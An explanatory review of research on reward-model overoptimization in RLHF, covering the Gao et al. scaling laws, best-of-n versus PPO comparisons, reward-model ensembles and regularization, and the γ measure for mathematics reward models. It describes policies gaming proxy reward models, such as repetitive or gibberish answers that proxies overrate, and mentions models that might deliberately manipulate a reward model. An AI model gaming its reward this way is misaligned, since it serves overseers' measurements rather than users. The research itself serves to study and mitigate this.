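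The penalty result surprised a commenter on the forum post, since it means the penalized and unpenalized runs learned different policies that the gold model happened to score the same. leogao had no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and that the extra steps "do something weird". The team had seen the effect in other environments but had also found settings where it disappeared, so they trusted it less than their other results.

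### Matching by proxy score works better

The curves for best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike when the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL. This is the paper's main evidence that best-of-n sampling can provide some information about reinforcement learning. Both methods push up the proxy score, so it is a natural measure of how much each has optimized.

Two differences remained. Early on, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so its proxy–gold gap was larger. Later, PPO peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n did. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to translate PPO's proxy scores into gold scores would at first have overestimated the gold scores and then underestimated their peak.

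PPO computes the proxy score at every step anyway, whereas gold scores may be expensive to collect. A best-of-n curve measured beforehand could therefore give a rough estimate of the gold score at each proxy score. It can't predict which proxy score a run will reach, however, and it doesn't cover proxy scores above the sampled range. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 answers averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 60,000 about 4.3, so sixty times as much sampling extends the range by only about one standard deviation.

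The comparison also used PPO without a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without changing the gold score, so adding it would shift the PPO curve towards higher proxy scores and change how closely it matches the best-of-n curve.

Alignment researchers have disagreed about how much can be concluded from the similarity, though there is a theoretical reason to expect it. If PPO with a KL penalty found the exact optimum of its objective, it would multiply each answer's probability under the base policy by an exponential function of the answer's proxy score, which is called exponential tilting. Like best-of-n, tilting treats answers with the same proxy score alike. Both methods would therefore average the same calibration curve with different weights, and a reward model whose top-scoring answers are bad would do poorly under both.

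Training changes a network's parameters, which can break the correlation between proxy and gold scores in a way that selection cannot. In the earlier bell-curve example, selection raised the gold score by 0.7 for every 1 it added to the proxy score. A trained policy could gain as much proxy score by getting better at the task, or by learning only a mannerism that the proxy scores highly, with no gain in gold score. The correlation between the two scores among the base policy's answers doesn't determine which happens. On this view, the 2022 plot shows what PPO did with one family of models, and another family could produce different curves.

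The second argument is safer to rely on for forecasting, because the team's PPO runs had no KL penalty and so were not approaching an exact tilted optimum.

### What the coefficients allow

Both β coefficients fell smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. The α for best-of-n also changed smoothly with size, but the same α fitted PPO at every size.

That last finding makes PPO rankings simpler than best-of-n rankings. If proxies A and B have the same α but different β, A's gold score under PPO exceeds B's by (β_B − β_A) d log d. Beyond 1 nat, this is positive whenever A has the smaller β, so A leads at every distance past that point. Larger proxies also gave better gold scores overall, so ranking this family by size, by best-of-n results or by PPO results gives broadly the same order.

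This result gives the test only limited support. The proxies shared an architecture and training labels, and a developer could have predicted their order from their sizes without drawing any samples. A best-of-n test is most needed for choosing between reward models of similar size that were trained on different data or with different methods, which the size experiment did not compare.

Training 12-million-parameter proxies on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization under both best-of-n and PPO. But the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed near chance. The team had also guessed that two proxies with the same validation loss would hold up equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Gold scores at n = 1,000 only weakly supported this.

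The experiment also gives no general way to convert best-of-n coefficients into PPO coefficients. A line fitted to β for PPO against β for best-of-n across the proxy sizes would describe only this family of reward models, and fitting it would require the PPO runs that the test was supposed to replace. The formulas also predict only gold scores. The team found no satisfactory formula for proxy scores under either method, and their fits were too low when extended to larger KL. The laws therefore don't predict the gap between proxy and gold scores, although Kim and colleagues later used the best-of-n law to calculate their score γ.

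Gao and colleagues suggest why the two β coefficients might fall together. They attribute most of α's shortfall to ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute most of β to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. A smaller β would then mean that the reward model stays accurate further from its training data, which should help under any optimization method. A forum commenter doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. In reply, leogao said that some of the noise can be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

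Policy size seemed to matter little. The team compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a better position and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and its proxy–gold gap was almost the same. If that held generally, researchers could learn a good deal about a large policy by testing a small one. But two sizes are little evidence, and a later experiment suggests that size does matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, which repeatedly draws pairs of answers from the current policy and trains it towards the preferred ones. Language models chose the preferred answer in each pair. When these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy of 8 billion parameters reached its best gold rating around step 130 and the one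 of 4 billion around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. These results are measured in training steps rather than KL, so they don't directly contradict the 2022 result.

The PPO formula can also be used to predict the effect of replacing the reward model partway through a run. If a run of distance d is split into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, the final gold score should be βd log k higher than with a single reward model. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail for large k. In any case, a best-of-n test of the original reward model would not measure its replacements.

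### The authors' caveats

All the reported experiments used one environment, although the team saw visually similar results on WebGPT's question-answering task. The team mostly used default PPO settings and warns that other settings might produce different trends. It also warns that results with a synthetic gold model may not transfer to human judgment, for example because reward models may share errors. The proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3 models, so any errors they all shared would not appear as a difference between proxy and gold scores.

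The setup measures only the harm from optimizing a learned proxy instead of the gold reward. It does not cover any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and leogao thought this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty. The team did not expect their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model. They wrote that the laws may not hold for models that can, and advised caution about extrapolating.

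### A 2026 law for the amount of data

The 2022 paper left the effect of the amount of preference data without a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL allowed to the policy, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

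$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The reasoning treats optimization as picking one answer from a large set whose gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain has two limits. First, a policy that moves K nats from a base policy that picks answers independently of their rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however good the reward information is. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't identify an answer better than the best of those, which is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average if all of them are relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the policy can gain nothing more from the data.

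This gives a rule for how far to optimize, and under it many more comparisons justify only a little more optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6. Unlike the 2022 formulas, though, the law doesn't include a decline from too much optimization. It describes the best that a well-chosen reward model and policy could achieve, and the theory guarantees a level close to that for a particular way of collecting comparisons and scoring answers. It doesn't predict how quickly an ordinary reward model becomes unreliable when a policy is optimized too far.

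A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The team drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score along each best-of-n curve. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is good evidence that the peaks grow as slowly as a logarithm. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference within the noise, and did slightly better than √log M when the labels for that proxy were noisy. With noise-free labels and larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better.

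Aouad and colleagues tested the law on best-of-n and exponential tilting, but not on reinforcement learning itself. They call exponential tilting an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and they applied it by reweighting the 8,192 answers already drawn from the base policy. The two methods gave nearly identical fits, as one would expect when both choose from the same pool by the same scores. Reweighting such a pool can produce a KL divergence of at most log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and it can't produce an answer that the base policy didn't write. The team lists policy training as future work.

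### No comparable law for GRPO

There appears to be no fitted law that gives gold reward as a function of KL under GRPO. The closest is a law for *training* reward in *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), which models the average reward during GRPO as a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring in thick oil. The reward usually starts slowly, climbs, and levels off. The formula explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward across three models and two group sizes, and group size made little difference to the average path.

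Those runs used GSM8K, where the reward is a check of the final answer. The formula describes the reward being optimized as a function of optimizer steps, so it corresponds to the proxy curve that Gao and colleagues could not fit, not to their gold curve. A reward can level off smoothly while the gold score rises, stays flat or falls.

Gold scores can also rise and then fall in newer kinds of reinforcement learning. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions against a written list of grading criteria improved on a separate gold measure until about step 240, where it reached 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. *Rubric Dropout* gives this curve over training steps, without a formula for it or a best-of-n run on the same reward for comparison.

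## Do improvements seen under best-of-n carry over to PPO?

A developer with a possible fix for a reward model, such as a new training loss, could test it with best-of-n first and run PPO only if the fix helps. This is sensible if fixes that improve the responses best-of-n selects also improve the policy PPO trains. Several research groups have tested fixes under both methods. The most informative studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used policies of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

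### Combining several reward models

One fix is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup, rebuilt with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one condition, the team reversed the labels on a quarter of the pairs, because human annotators disagree about that often.

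Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data from different random seeds. The team combined their scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

Suppose four proxies score an answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6. The mean is 2, the worst case is 1, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, where 4 is the variance. If all five proxies score another answer 1.5, its score is 1.5 under every rule. Averaging therefore ranks the first answer, which one proxy overrates, above the second, while the two conservative rules reverse that order.

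The team ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, which took roughly 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved the final gold score over single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither conservative rule showed overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the team found overoptimization hard to observe under best-of-n.

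The ensembles were less effective under PPO than under best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. A developer could therefore have chosen a conservative ensemble from the best-of-n results alone, but would still have needed a KL penalty to stop overoptimization under PPO.

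The team also measured how often the answer from an ensemble had a higher gold score than the answer from a single proxy to the same prompt. These are some of the win rates with noisy labels:

| Proxy size | Ensemble rule | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | mean | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million | uncertainty-weighted | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | uncertainty-weighted | 58.2% | 63.0% |
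| 1.3 billion | mean | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion | uncertainty-weighted | 73.8% | 63.1% |

All the rates are above 50%, but 50.8% is hardly an advantage because the PPO rates vary by about 3 points depending on which single proxy is used for comparison. The sizes of the gains under best-of-n and PPO match poorly. Under best-of-n, uncertainty weighting appears to help the largest proxies far more than those with 44 million parameters, but under PPO it helps both equally. With the largest proxies, averaging does almost as well as uncertainty weighting under best-of-n but is 7 points behind under PPO.

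The proxies' disagreement during training suggests why averaging does worse under PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained against their mean score, but only about 20% when it was trained against the uncertainty-weighted score. PPO was evidently moving the policy toward answers that some proxies overrated, and averaging did little to discourage this. Best-of-n can pick such answers only if the base policy already writes them.

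Best-of-n and PPO also failed in different ways. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-n with a single proxy returned one sentence that ended up describing a direct flight from San Francisco. The policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right airport, then repeatedly called it a major hub. The team saw long, repetitive answers like this under PPO and shorter answers under best-of-n.

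### Preserving what the language model learned

An ensemble multiplies the cost of scoring. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to improve a single reward model instead. The scoring layer added to the language model starts with random weights, and training the two together can distort what the language model had learned, which hurts on prompts and answers unlike the training data. The team therefore kept the original output layer alongside the scoring layer. Both layers read the same hidden states, which are the network's internal representation of the text, and the training loss was

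$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on preference pairs. In the version that worked best, the second term trains the network to give the preferred answer a high probability as text. With α = 0.01, this regularization is weak, but it pushes the hidden states to stay useful for generating text as well as for scoring.

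The team trained proxy reward models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They used the same proxies for best-of-n, with n up to 405, and for PPO without a KL penalty. The policy had 2 billion parameters in both tests.

The regularized reward model did best under both best-of-n and PPO. With the larger proxies, the responses it selected in best-of-n gained about 1.5 in gold score, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model. Under PPO, the gold score rose along with the proxy score when the reward model was regularized. When GPT-4o judged the resulting policies on 100 prompts, the policy trained against the regularized reward model won 73, lost 21 and tied 6 against the policy trained with the ordinary one. With the smaller proxies, it won 68 and lost 27. The paper reports these win rates only for PPO, so they can't be compared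 with best-of-n to tell whether the advantage grew or shrank.

The ordinary reward models did much worse under PPO than their best-of-n results suggested. Some of their gold curves flattened or dipped under best-of-n beyond 4 nats of KL divergence (about n = 150), but under PPO, gold scores began to fall early in training.

The ranking of the other methods was less stable. The team tried ensembles of three reward models, combined by taking the average or the minimum of their scores. Taking the minimum was among the more robust alternatives under best-of-n, but in two of the paper's examples, the policy trained with PPO against the minimum produced gibberish. When asked how to get a kite into the air, it began normally and then repeated the same two meaningless words. The policy trained against the average gave sensible advice. These are individual examples rather than average gold scores,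 but they show a failure that best-of-n was very unlikely to reveal, because a base policy almost never writes such text and 405 draws are unlikely to contain any. Taking the minimum also doesn't prevent this failure if all three reward models overrate the gibberish.

This conflicts with the earlier ensemble study, in which using the minimum score from five proxies reduced overoptimization under PPO even without a penalty. That study used different models and data, and a learning rate one-tenth as large. Nobody has determined which of these differences explains the conflicting results, so whether a fix carries over to PPO may depend on how the developer runs PPO as well as on the reward model.

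Label smoothing's poor performance carried over more clearly. This method trains the reward model to be slightly less certain of each label, in case the label is wrong. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, it did worse than the other methods under both best-of-n and PPO, and gold scores fell quickly while proxy scores rose. This failure would not have been visible from accuracy. In a separate experiment with the same base model and 40,000 comparisons, label smoothing raised the average score on RewardBench, a fixed set of preference pairs, from 68.2 to 72.1.

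### Ten reward models take turns as gold

Studies of individual fixes compare only a few reward models. To get many more comparisons, Wen and colleagues trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. They then optimized the same policy against each reward model, using both best-of-1,280 and PPO.

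The team wanted to measure *regret*, the gold reward lost by optimizing a proxy instead of the gold reward itself. If $J(\pi)$ is the average gold reward of policy π, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies at the same KL divergence from the base policy, the ideal measure is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max J - J(\pi)}{\max J - \min J}.$$

It is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Nobody can find those two policies in practice, so the team used a *normalised drop ratio*:

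$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here π₀ is the base policy, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* is the policy optimized directly against the gold reward with the same settings. If direct optimization raises the gold score by 2.0 and the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A negative ratio means that optimizing against the proxy lowered the gold score below the base policy's. The paper calls this ratio regret, but a *higher* value is better, so its correlations with accuracy are positive.

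Those are the correlations given earlier, 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. The paper also reports another rank correlation, Kendall's, which is easier to interpret because it depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. It was 0.66 under best-of-n and 0.47 under PPO, so the more accurate of two proxies also gave the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% under PPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a theoretical reason why accuracy might matter less in training. It proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF.

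None of these figures directly compares best-of-n with PPO. An appendix shows the ratios for all combinations in two grids, one for each method, and reports more extreme values under PPO. It doesn't give the correlation between the grids, which would measure how well best-of-n results predict PPO results. The correlations with accuracy can't replace it, because two quantities that correlate at 0.75 and 0.61 with a third may correlate with each other at anything from slightly below zero to about 0.98.

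The experiments do show that best-of-n and PPO depend on different properties of a reward model. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by gold score and measured accuracy on pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy at telling middling answers from poor ones best predicted results under best-of-n, while accuracy at telling good answers from middling ones best predicted results under PPO. They suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively and moves the policy toward higher-ranked answers, so the reward model's judgments of those answers matter more.

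The other difference is that a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted its results on those prompts much better under best-of-n (a rank correlation of 0.61) than under PPO (0.15). Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, but PPO updates one set of parameters using all the prompts, so what the policy learns from chat or safety prompts may change how it answers mathematics questions. If it does, a best-of-n test on mathematics prompts alone could miss damage from the rest of the training mix.

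The evidence is mixed on whether a KL penalty, which keeps PPO closer to the base policy, makes its results more predictable. As the coefficient increased from 0 to 0.05, the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose from 0.48 to 0.67, then slipped to 0.63 at 0.1. But accuracy became worse at identifying the best proxy. The 0.48 is also puzzling, because the main experiment gave 0.61 with the same reward models and no penalty. That discrepancy is almost as large as the difference between best-of-n and PPO, so variation between runs may partly explain that difference.

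### Newer fixes

Two more recent papers test a new kind of reward model under both best-of-n and PPO, but neither makes the two tests comparable. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss so that the preferred answer must beat the rejected one by a margin, which is larger when the two answers are similar in meaning and the reward model scores them almost equally. In a best-of-n test on 300 prompts, the gold score kept rising up to n = 405, while the scores for several other methods flattened or declined after about n = 19 (2 nats). After PPO with a different policy, the average over nine benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 58.6, compared with 56.9 for training against an existing Skywork reward model. Both results favor the new loss, but the two tests use different competing reward models, policies and measures of quality.

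*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) built the reward score from many non-negative factors and pushed most of them toward zero, to make the reward model rely less on superficial features such as length. In best-of-n tests with 2-billion-parameter reward models, the new model's scores kept tracking the gold reward as n grew, while a standard reward model's did not. The PPO test used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and two policies.

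For one policy, the eight benchmark scores in the paper's table average 62.3 after training with the new reward model, 62.8 with Skywork's and 62.1 before training, so the new reward model ended slightly behind Skywork's. The paper prints the last two averages as 56.9 and 55.7, which don't match the listed scores. For the other policy, the new reward model led clearly, with 75.0 against 67.5, but most of that lead came from two benchmarks, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and Race (a reading test). The best-of-n advantage may have carried over to PPO, but these results can't establish that it did.

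Research that proposes a fix is also likely to overstate how often the direction of an effect carries over, because a fix that worked under best-of-n but failed under PPO would make a weak paper and might never be published. Methods included only for comparison are less prone to this bias, and their results are more mixed. Label smoothing failed under both best-of-n and PPO, while taking the minimum of three reward models looked good under best-of-n but produced gibberish under PPO. A fix that helps under best-of-n is still a better candidate for a PPO run than one that doesn't. But the size of the best-of-n gain is a poor estimate of the gain under PPO, and a gold curve that never falls under best-of-n does not justify leaving out the KL penalty in PPO.

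## Fourteen mathematics reward models: best-of-n divergence against PPO results

Wen and colleagues optimized one policy against ten reward models, with both best-of-n and PPO, but did not report how well the best-of-n results predicted the PPO results. In May 2025, Kim and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. For each of fourteen publicly available reward models, they calculated a best-of-n measure called γ and compared it with the share of mathematics problems that a policy solved after PPO against that reward model.

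Reward models with a lower γ usually produced better policies. For each of the two policies tested, a linear fit on γ explains more than 70% of the variation in PPO results (r² > 0.7). But the PPO runs were mild, and the best and worst resulting policies were only about four percentage points apart.

### What γ measures

The calculation starts from the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, in which the gold reward gained is x(α − βx) and x is the square root of the KL divergence. Kim and colleagues fit this formula to two curves. The first, f, comes from letting the gold reward itself pick the best of n answers. The second, g, comes from letting the proxy pick. Then

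$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

The integrals run up to the largest n, which is 1,024. That is 5.9 nats, so k is about 2.4. (The paper calls k the largest KL divergence, but its curves are functions of the square root.)

γ compares two curves that both show gold reward, although the paper calls f the gold curve and g the proxy curve. The appendix plots the gold score of the answer that the proxy picks, and the reward model that serves as the gold standard gets a γ of exactly 0. The proxy's scores only determine which answer is picked, so doubling all of them would leave γ unchanged.

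γ is therefore the share of the available gold reward that a tester loses by letting the proxy choose, averaged over the curve. It is close to one minus the normalised drop ratio that Wen and colleagues used.

The area under a fitted curve is αk²/2 − βk³/3, which makes a small example easy to work out. Take k = 2.4 and suppose that picking by correctness gives α = 0.30 and β = 0.05. The area under f is 0.30 × 2.88 − 0.05 × 4.608 = 0.634. Two invented proxies compare with it as follows:

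| | α | β | Area under g | γ | Highest accuracy gain | Gain at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.248 | 0.61 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Proxy B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.64 | 19 points | 19 points |

Proxy A's gold curve peaks and then starts to fall, while proxy B's never falls and ends six points higher. Yet B has the larger γ, because it improves more slowly at small n. Kim and colleagues call γ the "degree of overoptimization", but a high γ can equally come from a reward model that is weak at telling good answers from bad ones. So a correlation between γ and PPO results doesn't show that overoptimization under best-of-n predicts overoptimization under PPO.

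### The reward models and the PPO runs

Nine of the fourteen reward models give one score to a whole answer. The other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Kim and colleagues combined the step scores with a geometric mean, because multiplying them would penalize long solutions. If every step scores 0.9, the product is 0.66 for four steps and 0.43 for eight, but the geometric mean is 0.9 for both.

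The two policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general assistant. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 high-school problems.

They calculated γ once with a strong process reward model as the gold reward and once with correctness itself. The process reward model was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, which had picked correct answers most often in a best-of-64 test. For Llama, the two versions of γ aren't separate checks, because the first is almost exactly 0.567 times the second for 12 of the 13 remaining reward models. The figures below all use correctness.

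The team trained each policy with PPO on 30,000 problems from the MetaMATH dataset, in two passes, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 for Mistral and 0.08 for Llama. They lacked the resources to run PPO with every reward model. Process reward models also need solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and it was hard to make Llama write them that way. The team used ten reward models for Mistral, including three process reward models, and nine for Llama, none of them process reward models.

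### The results for each reward model

The appendix lists the results for every reward model. These are the twelve that went through PPO with at least one of the policies, in order of their γ for Mistral (PRM stands for process reward model):

| Reward model | γ, Mistral | Best-of-64, Mistral | PPO, Mistral | γ, Llama | PPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 PRM | 0.416 | 56.2% | 29.4% | 0.435 | – |
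| Qwen2.5-Math PRM | 0.457 | 52.8% | 30.2% | 0.349 | – |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.598 | 46.0% | 29.4% | 0.540 | 28.9% |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.661 | 41.6% | – | 0.598 | 29.4% |
| GRM Llama-3 8B | 0.736 | 39.6% | 28.0% | 0.772 | 27.8% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 0.752 | 39.4% | 28.8% | 0.736 | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.782 | 37.8% | 27.2% | 0.817 | 28.2% |
| Eurus 7B | 0.801 | 35.6% | 29.2% | 0.743 | 27.2% |
| Llemma PRM 7B | 0.888 | 32.2% | 27.4% | 0.910 | – |
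| GRM Gemma 2B | 0.924 | 29.6% | – | 0.852 | 27.5% |
| Beaver 7B | 0.970 | 29.6% | 26.8% | 0.949 | 25.6% |
| OASST 1.4B | 0.994 | 26.2% | 26.0% | 1.018 | 25.2% |

OASST's γ for Llama is above 1 because its picks were, on the whole, slightly worse than random answers.

These figures give an r² between γ and the PPO results of 0.75 for Mistral and 0.82 for Llama, and a rank correlation of 0.87 for both. The reward model with the lower γ produced the better policy in 38 of 44 pairs for Mistral, excluding one tie, and in 31 of 36 for Llama, or 86% in each case. Choosing the reward model with the lowest γ would have produced a policy 0.8 points below the best available for Mistral and 0.5 points below it for Llama.

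Eurus moves the most between the two rankings. With Mistral, it ranks seventh of ten by γ but fourth after PPO, while with Llama it falls from fourth of nine to seventh. ArmoRM also reverses direction, falling from sixth to eighth with Mistral and rising from sixth to fourth with Llama. If γ missed a property of Eurus that matters to PPO, the error would probably be the same with both policies. The reversal looks more like noise, or like an interaction between the reward model and the policy that γ doesn't capture even though it uses that policy's own answers.

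γ correlates even more strongly with best-of-n results, but this correlation is less informative. On MATH500, r² between γ and best-of-64 accuracy for Mistral is 0.99 over all fourteen reward models. Both γ and best-of-64 accuracy measure how often the same reward models pick correct answers by the same policy to the same problems, so they were almost certain to correlate closely. Gaokao-math, a set of 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam in English translation, is a fairer test. Its r² is 0.89, so γ measured on one set of problems also predicts best-of-n accuracy on another.

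### How firm the correlation is

With only ten reward models, the estimates are imprecise. An r² of 0.7 has a rough 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.92, and the recalculated 0.75 for Mistral has one of about 0.27 to 0.94. Both intervals exclude zero, but they range from a forecast too weak to be much use to one that is nearly perfect. The Llama results add a little evidence, but seven of their nine reward models are also among the ten.

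Two bad reward models also account for much of the correlation. Beaver was trained on safety preferences, and OASST is a small general-purpose model. Both have a γ near 1, and they produced the worst policies in both experiments. Without them, r² falls from 0.75 to 0.59 for Mistral and from 0.82 to 0.57 for Llama, and the share of correctly ordered pairs falls to 78% and 76%. Identifying reward models that can't judge mathematics is useful, but a developer would probably have excluded these two anyway. γ is less reliable for the harder choice between serious candidates.

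The PPO scores are noisy. A policy that solves about 28% of 500 problems has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and all ten Mistral results lie between 26.0% and 30.2%, a range of 21 problems. Eurus finished ahead of Skywork-Reward by two problems. Every policy answered the same problems, so much of the error is shared and cancels when they are compared, which is presumably why a clear pattern could appear despite the noise. However, the paper gives only one score for each reward model, so we cannot tell how much the ranking would change if the team repeated the training.

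### Cheaper measures predicted PPO about as well

To calculate γ, each reward model has to score more than 500,000 answers. A PPO run that makes two passes over 30,000 problems, with one answer per problem in each pass, needs only about 60,000 scores. PPO takes far more compute per answer, but a forecast might not need all 500,000 scores.

Plain best-of-64 accuracy predicts the PPO results nearly as well as γ, with a sixteenth as many samples. Its r² with the PPO results is 0.72 for both policies, compared with 0.75 and 0.82 for γ. For Mistral, it ranks the ten reward models in the same order as γ. For Llama, its rank correlation with PPO is 0.80, slightly lower than γ's. With so few reward models, these differences are too small to justify preferring γ.

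Kim and colleagues wanted a fixed benchmark that would track γ with even less computation. In October 2024 they had proposed a mathematics benchmark, RewardMATH, and reported in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that its scores correlated strongly with the results of optimized policies. In the 2025 paper they compared 16 benchmark designs, which differ in where the correct and incorrect solutions come from, how many of each there are, and how they turn scores into a result.

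Strict scoring gives a reward model credit for a problem only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one. Pairwise scoring gives credit for the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the model ranks in the right order. Suppose a problem has three correct and three incorrect solutions, and the model misranks only one pair. It gets 0 under strict scoring and 8/9 under pairwise scoring.

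The table shows the Mistral policy's results for six of the designs. The paper gives the PPO figures for the last two, and the other four can be calculated from the benchmark scores in its appendix.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | r² with γ (14 models) | r² with PPO (10 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by a person | 1, by GPT-4 before RLHF | one pair | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a mix of models | one pair | 0.82 | 0.73 |
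| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from a mix of models | strict | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from a mix of models | pairwise | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3, from a mix of models | 3, from a mix of models | strict | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 3, from a mix of models | 3, from a mix of models | pairwise | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The first row is the mathematics part of RewardBench, whose scores don't predict the PPO results. Replacing the solutions, but still comparing one pair per problem, raises r² to 0.73. The last two designs predicted the PPO results about as well as γ did. They need six scores per problem, or about 3,000 per reward model, which is less than a hundredth of the scoring that best-of-n needs. In this experiment, the main advantage of best-of-n was therefore over a badly built benchmark.

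### Why the closest match to γ was not the best predictor

The designs in the last two rows of the table use the same six solutions to each problem. Strict scoring tracks γ better, at 0.94 against 0.89, but pairwise scoring predicts PPO results better, at 0.83 against 0.74, which puzzled Kim and colleagues.

They attribute this to how each method uses the reward model's scores. Best-of-n returns only the top answer, so it depends on precise ranking. PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples, so they argue that a steady learning signal matters more for it than strict ranking. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, and conclude that benchmark developers should use the degree of overoptimization as "a useful tool, rather than the end goal".

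The strict design's r² of 0.74 needs no such explanation. γ itself predicts PPO results with an r² of 0.75, and the strict design nearly reproduces γ. Goodhart's law doesn't really apply either, because nobody had been tuning reward models or benchmarks to suit γ. None of this explains why the pairwise design predicted PPO results better than γ did.

The pairwise design may not predict PPO results better than the strict design in any way that matters to someone choosing a reward model. The two designs order the ten reward models slightly differently, but each order has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the order after PPO. The pairwise design has a higher r² because its scores lie closer to a straight line against the PPO results. The difference between 0.74 and 0.83 is about one standard error in a statistical test for comparing two correlations with the same outcome. The team also noticed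 this difference after examining 16 designs, which makes one of this size easier to find by chance.

Their view has some support. Pairwise scoring also predicted PPO slightly better than strict scoring in the designs with nine incorrect solutions, at 0.70 against 0.67, and for the Llama policy, where the last two designs get 0.82 and 0.78. These comparisons share most of their reward models, so they are not independent confirmations. Theory about the spacing of a reward model's scores gives good grounds for thinking that PPO depends on more than the ranking. But Kim and colleagues didn't measure how steady each reward model's signal was, so their experiment can't show that steadiness made the difference.

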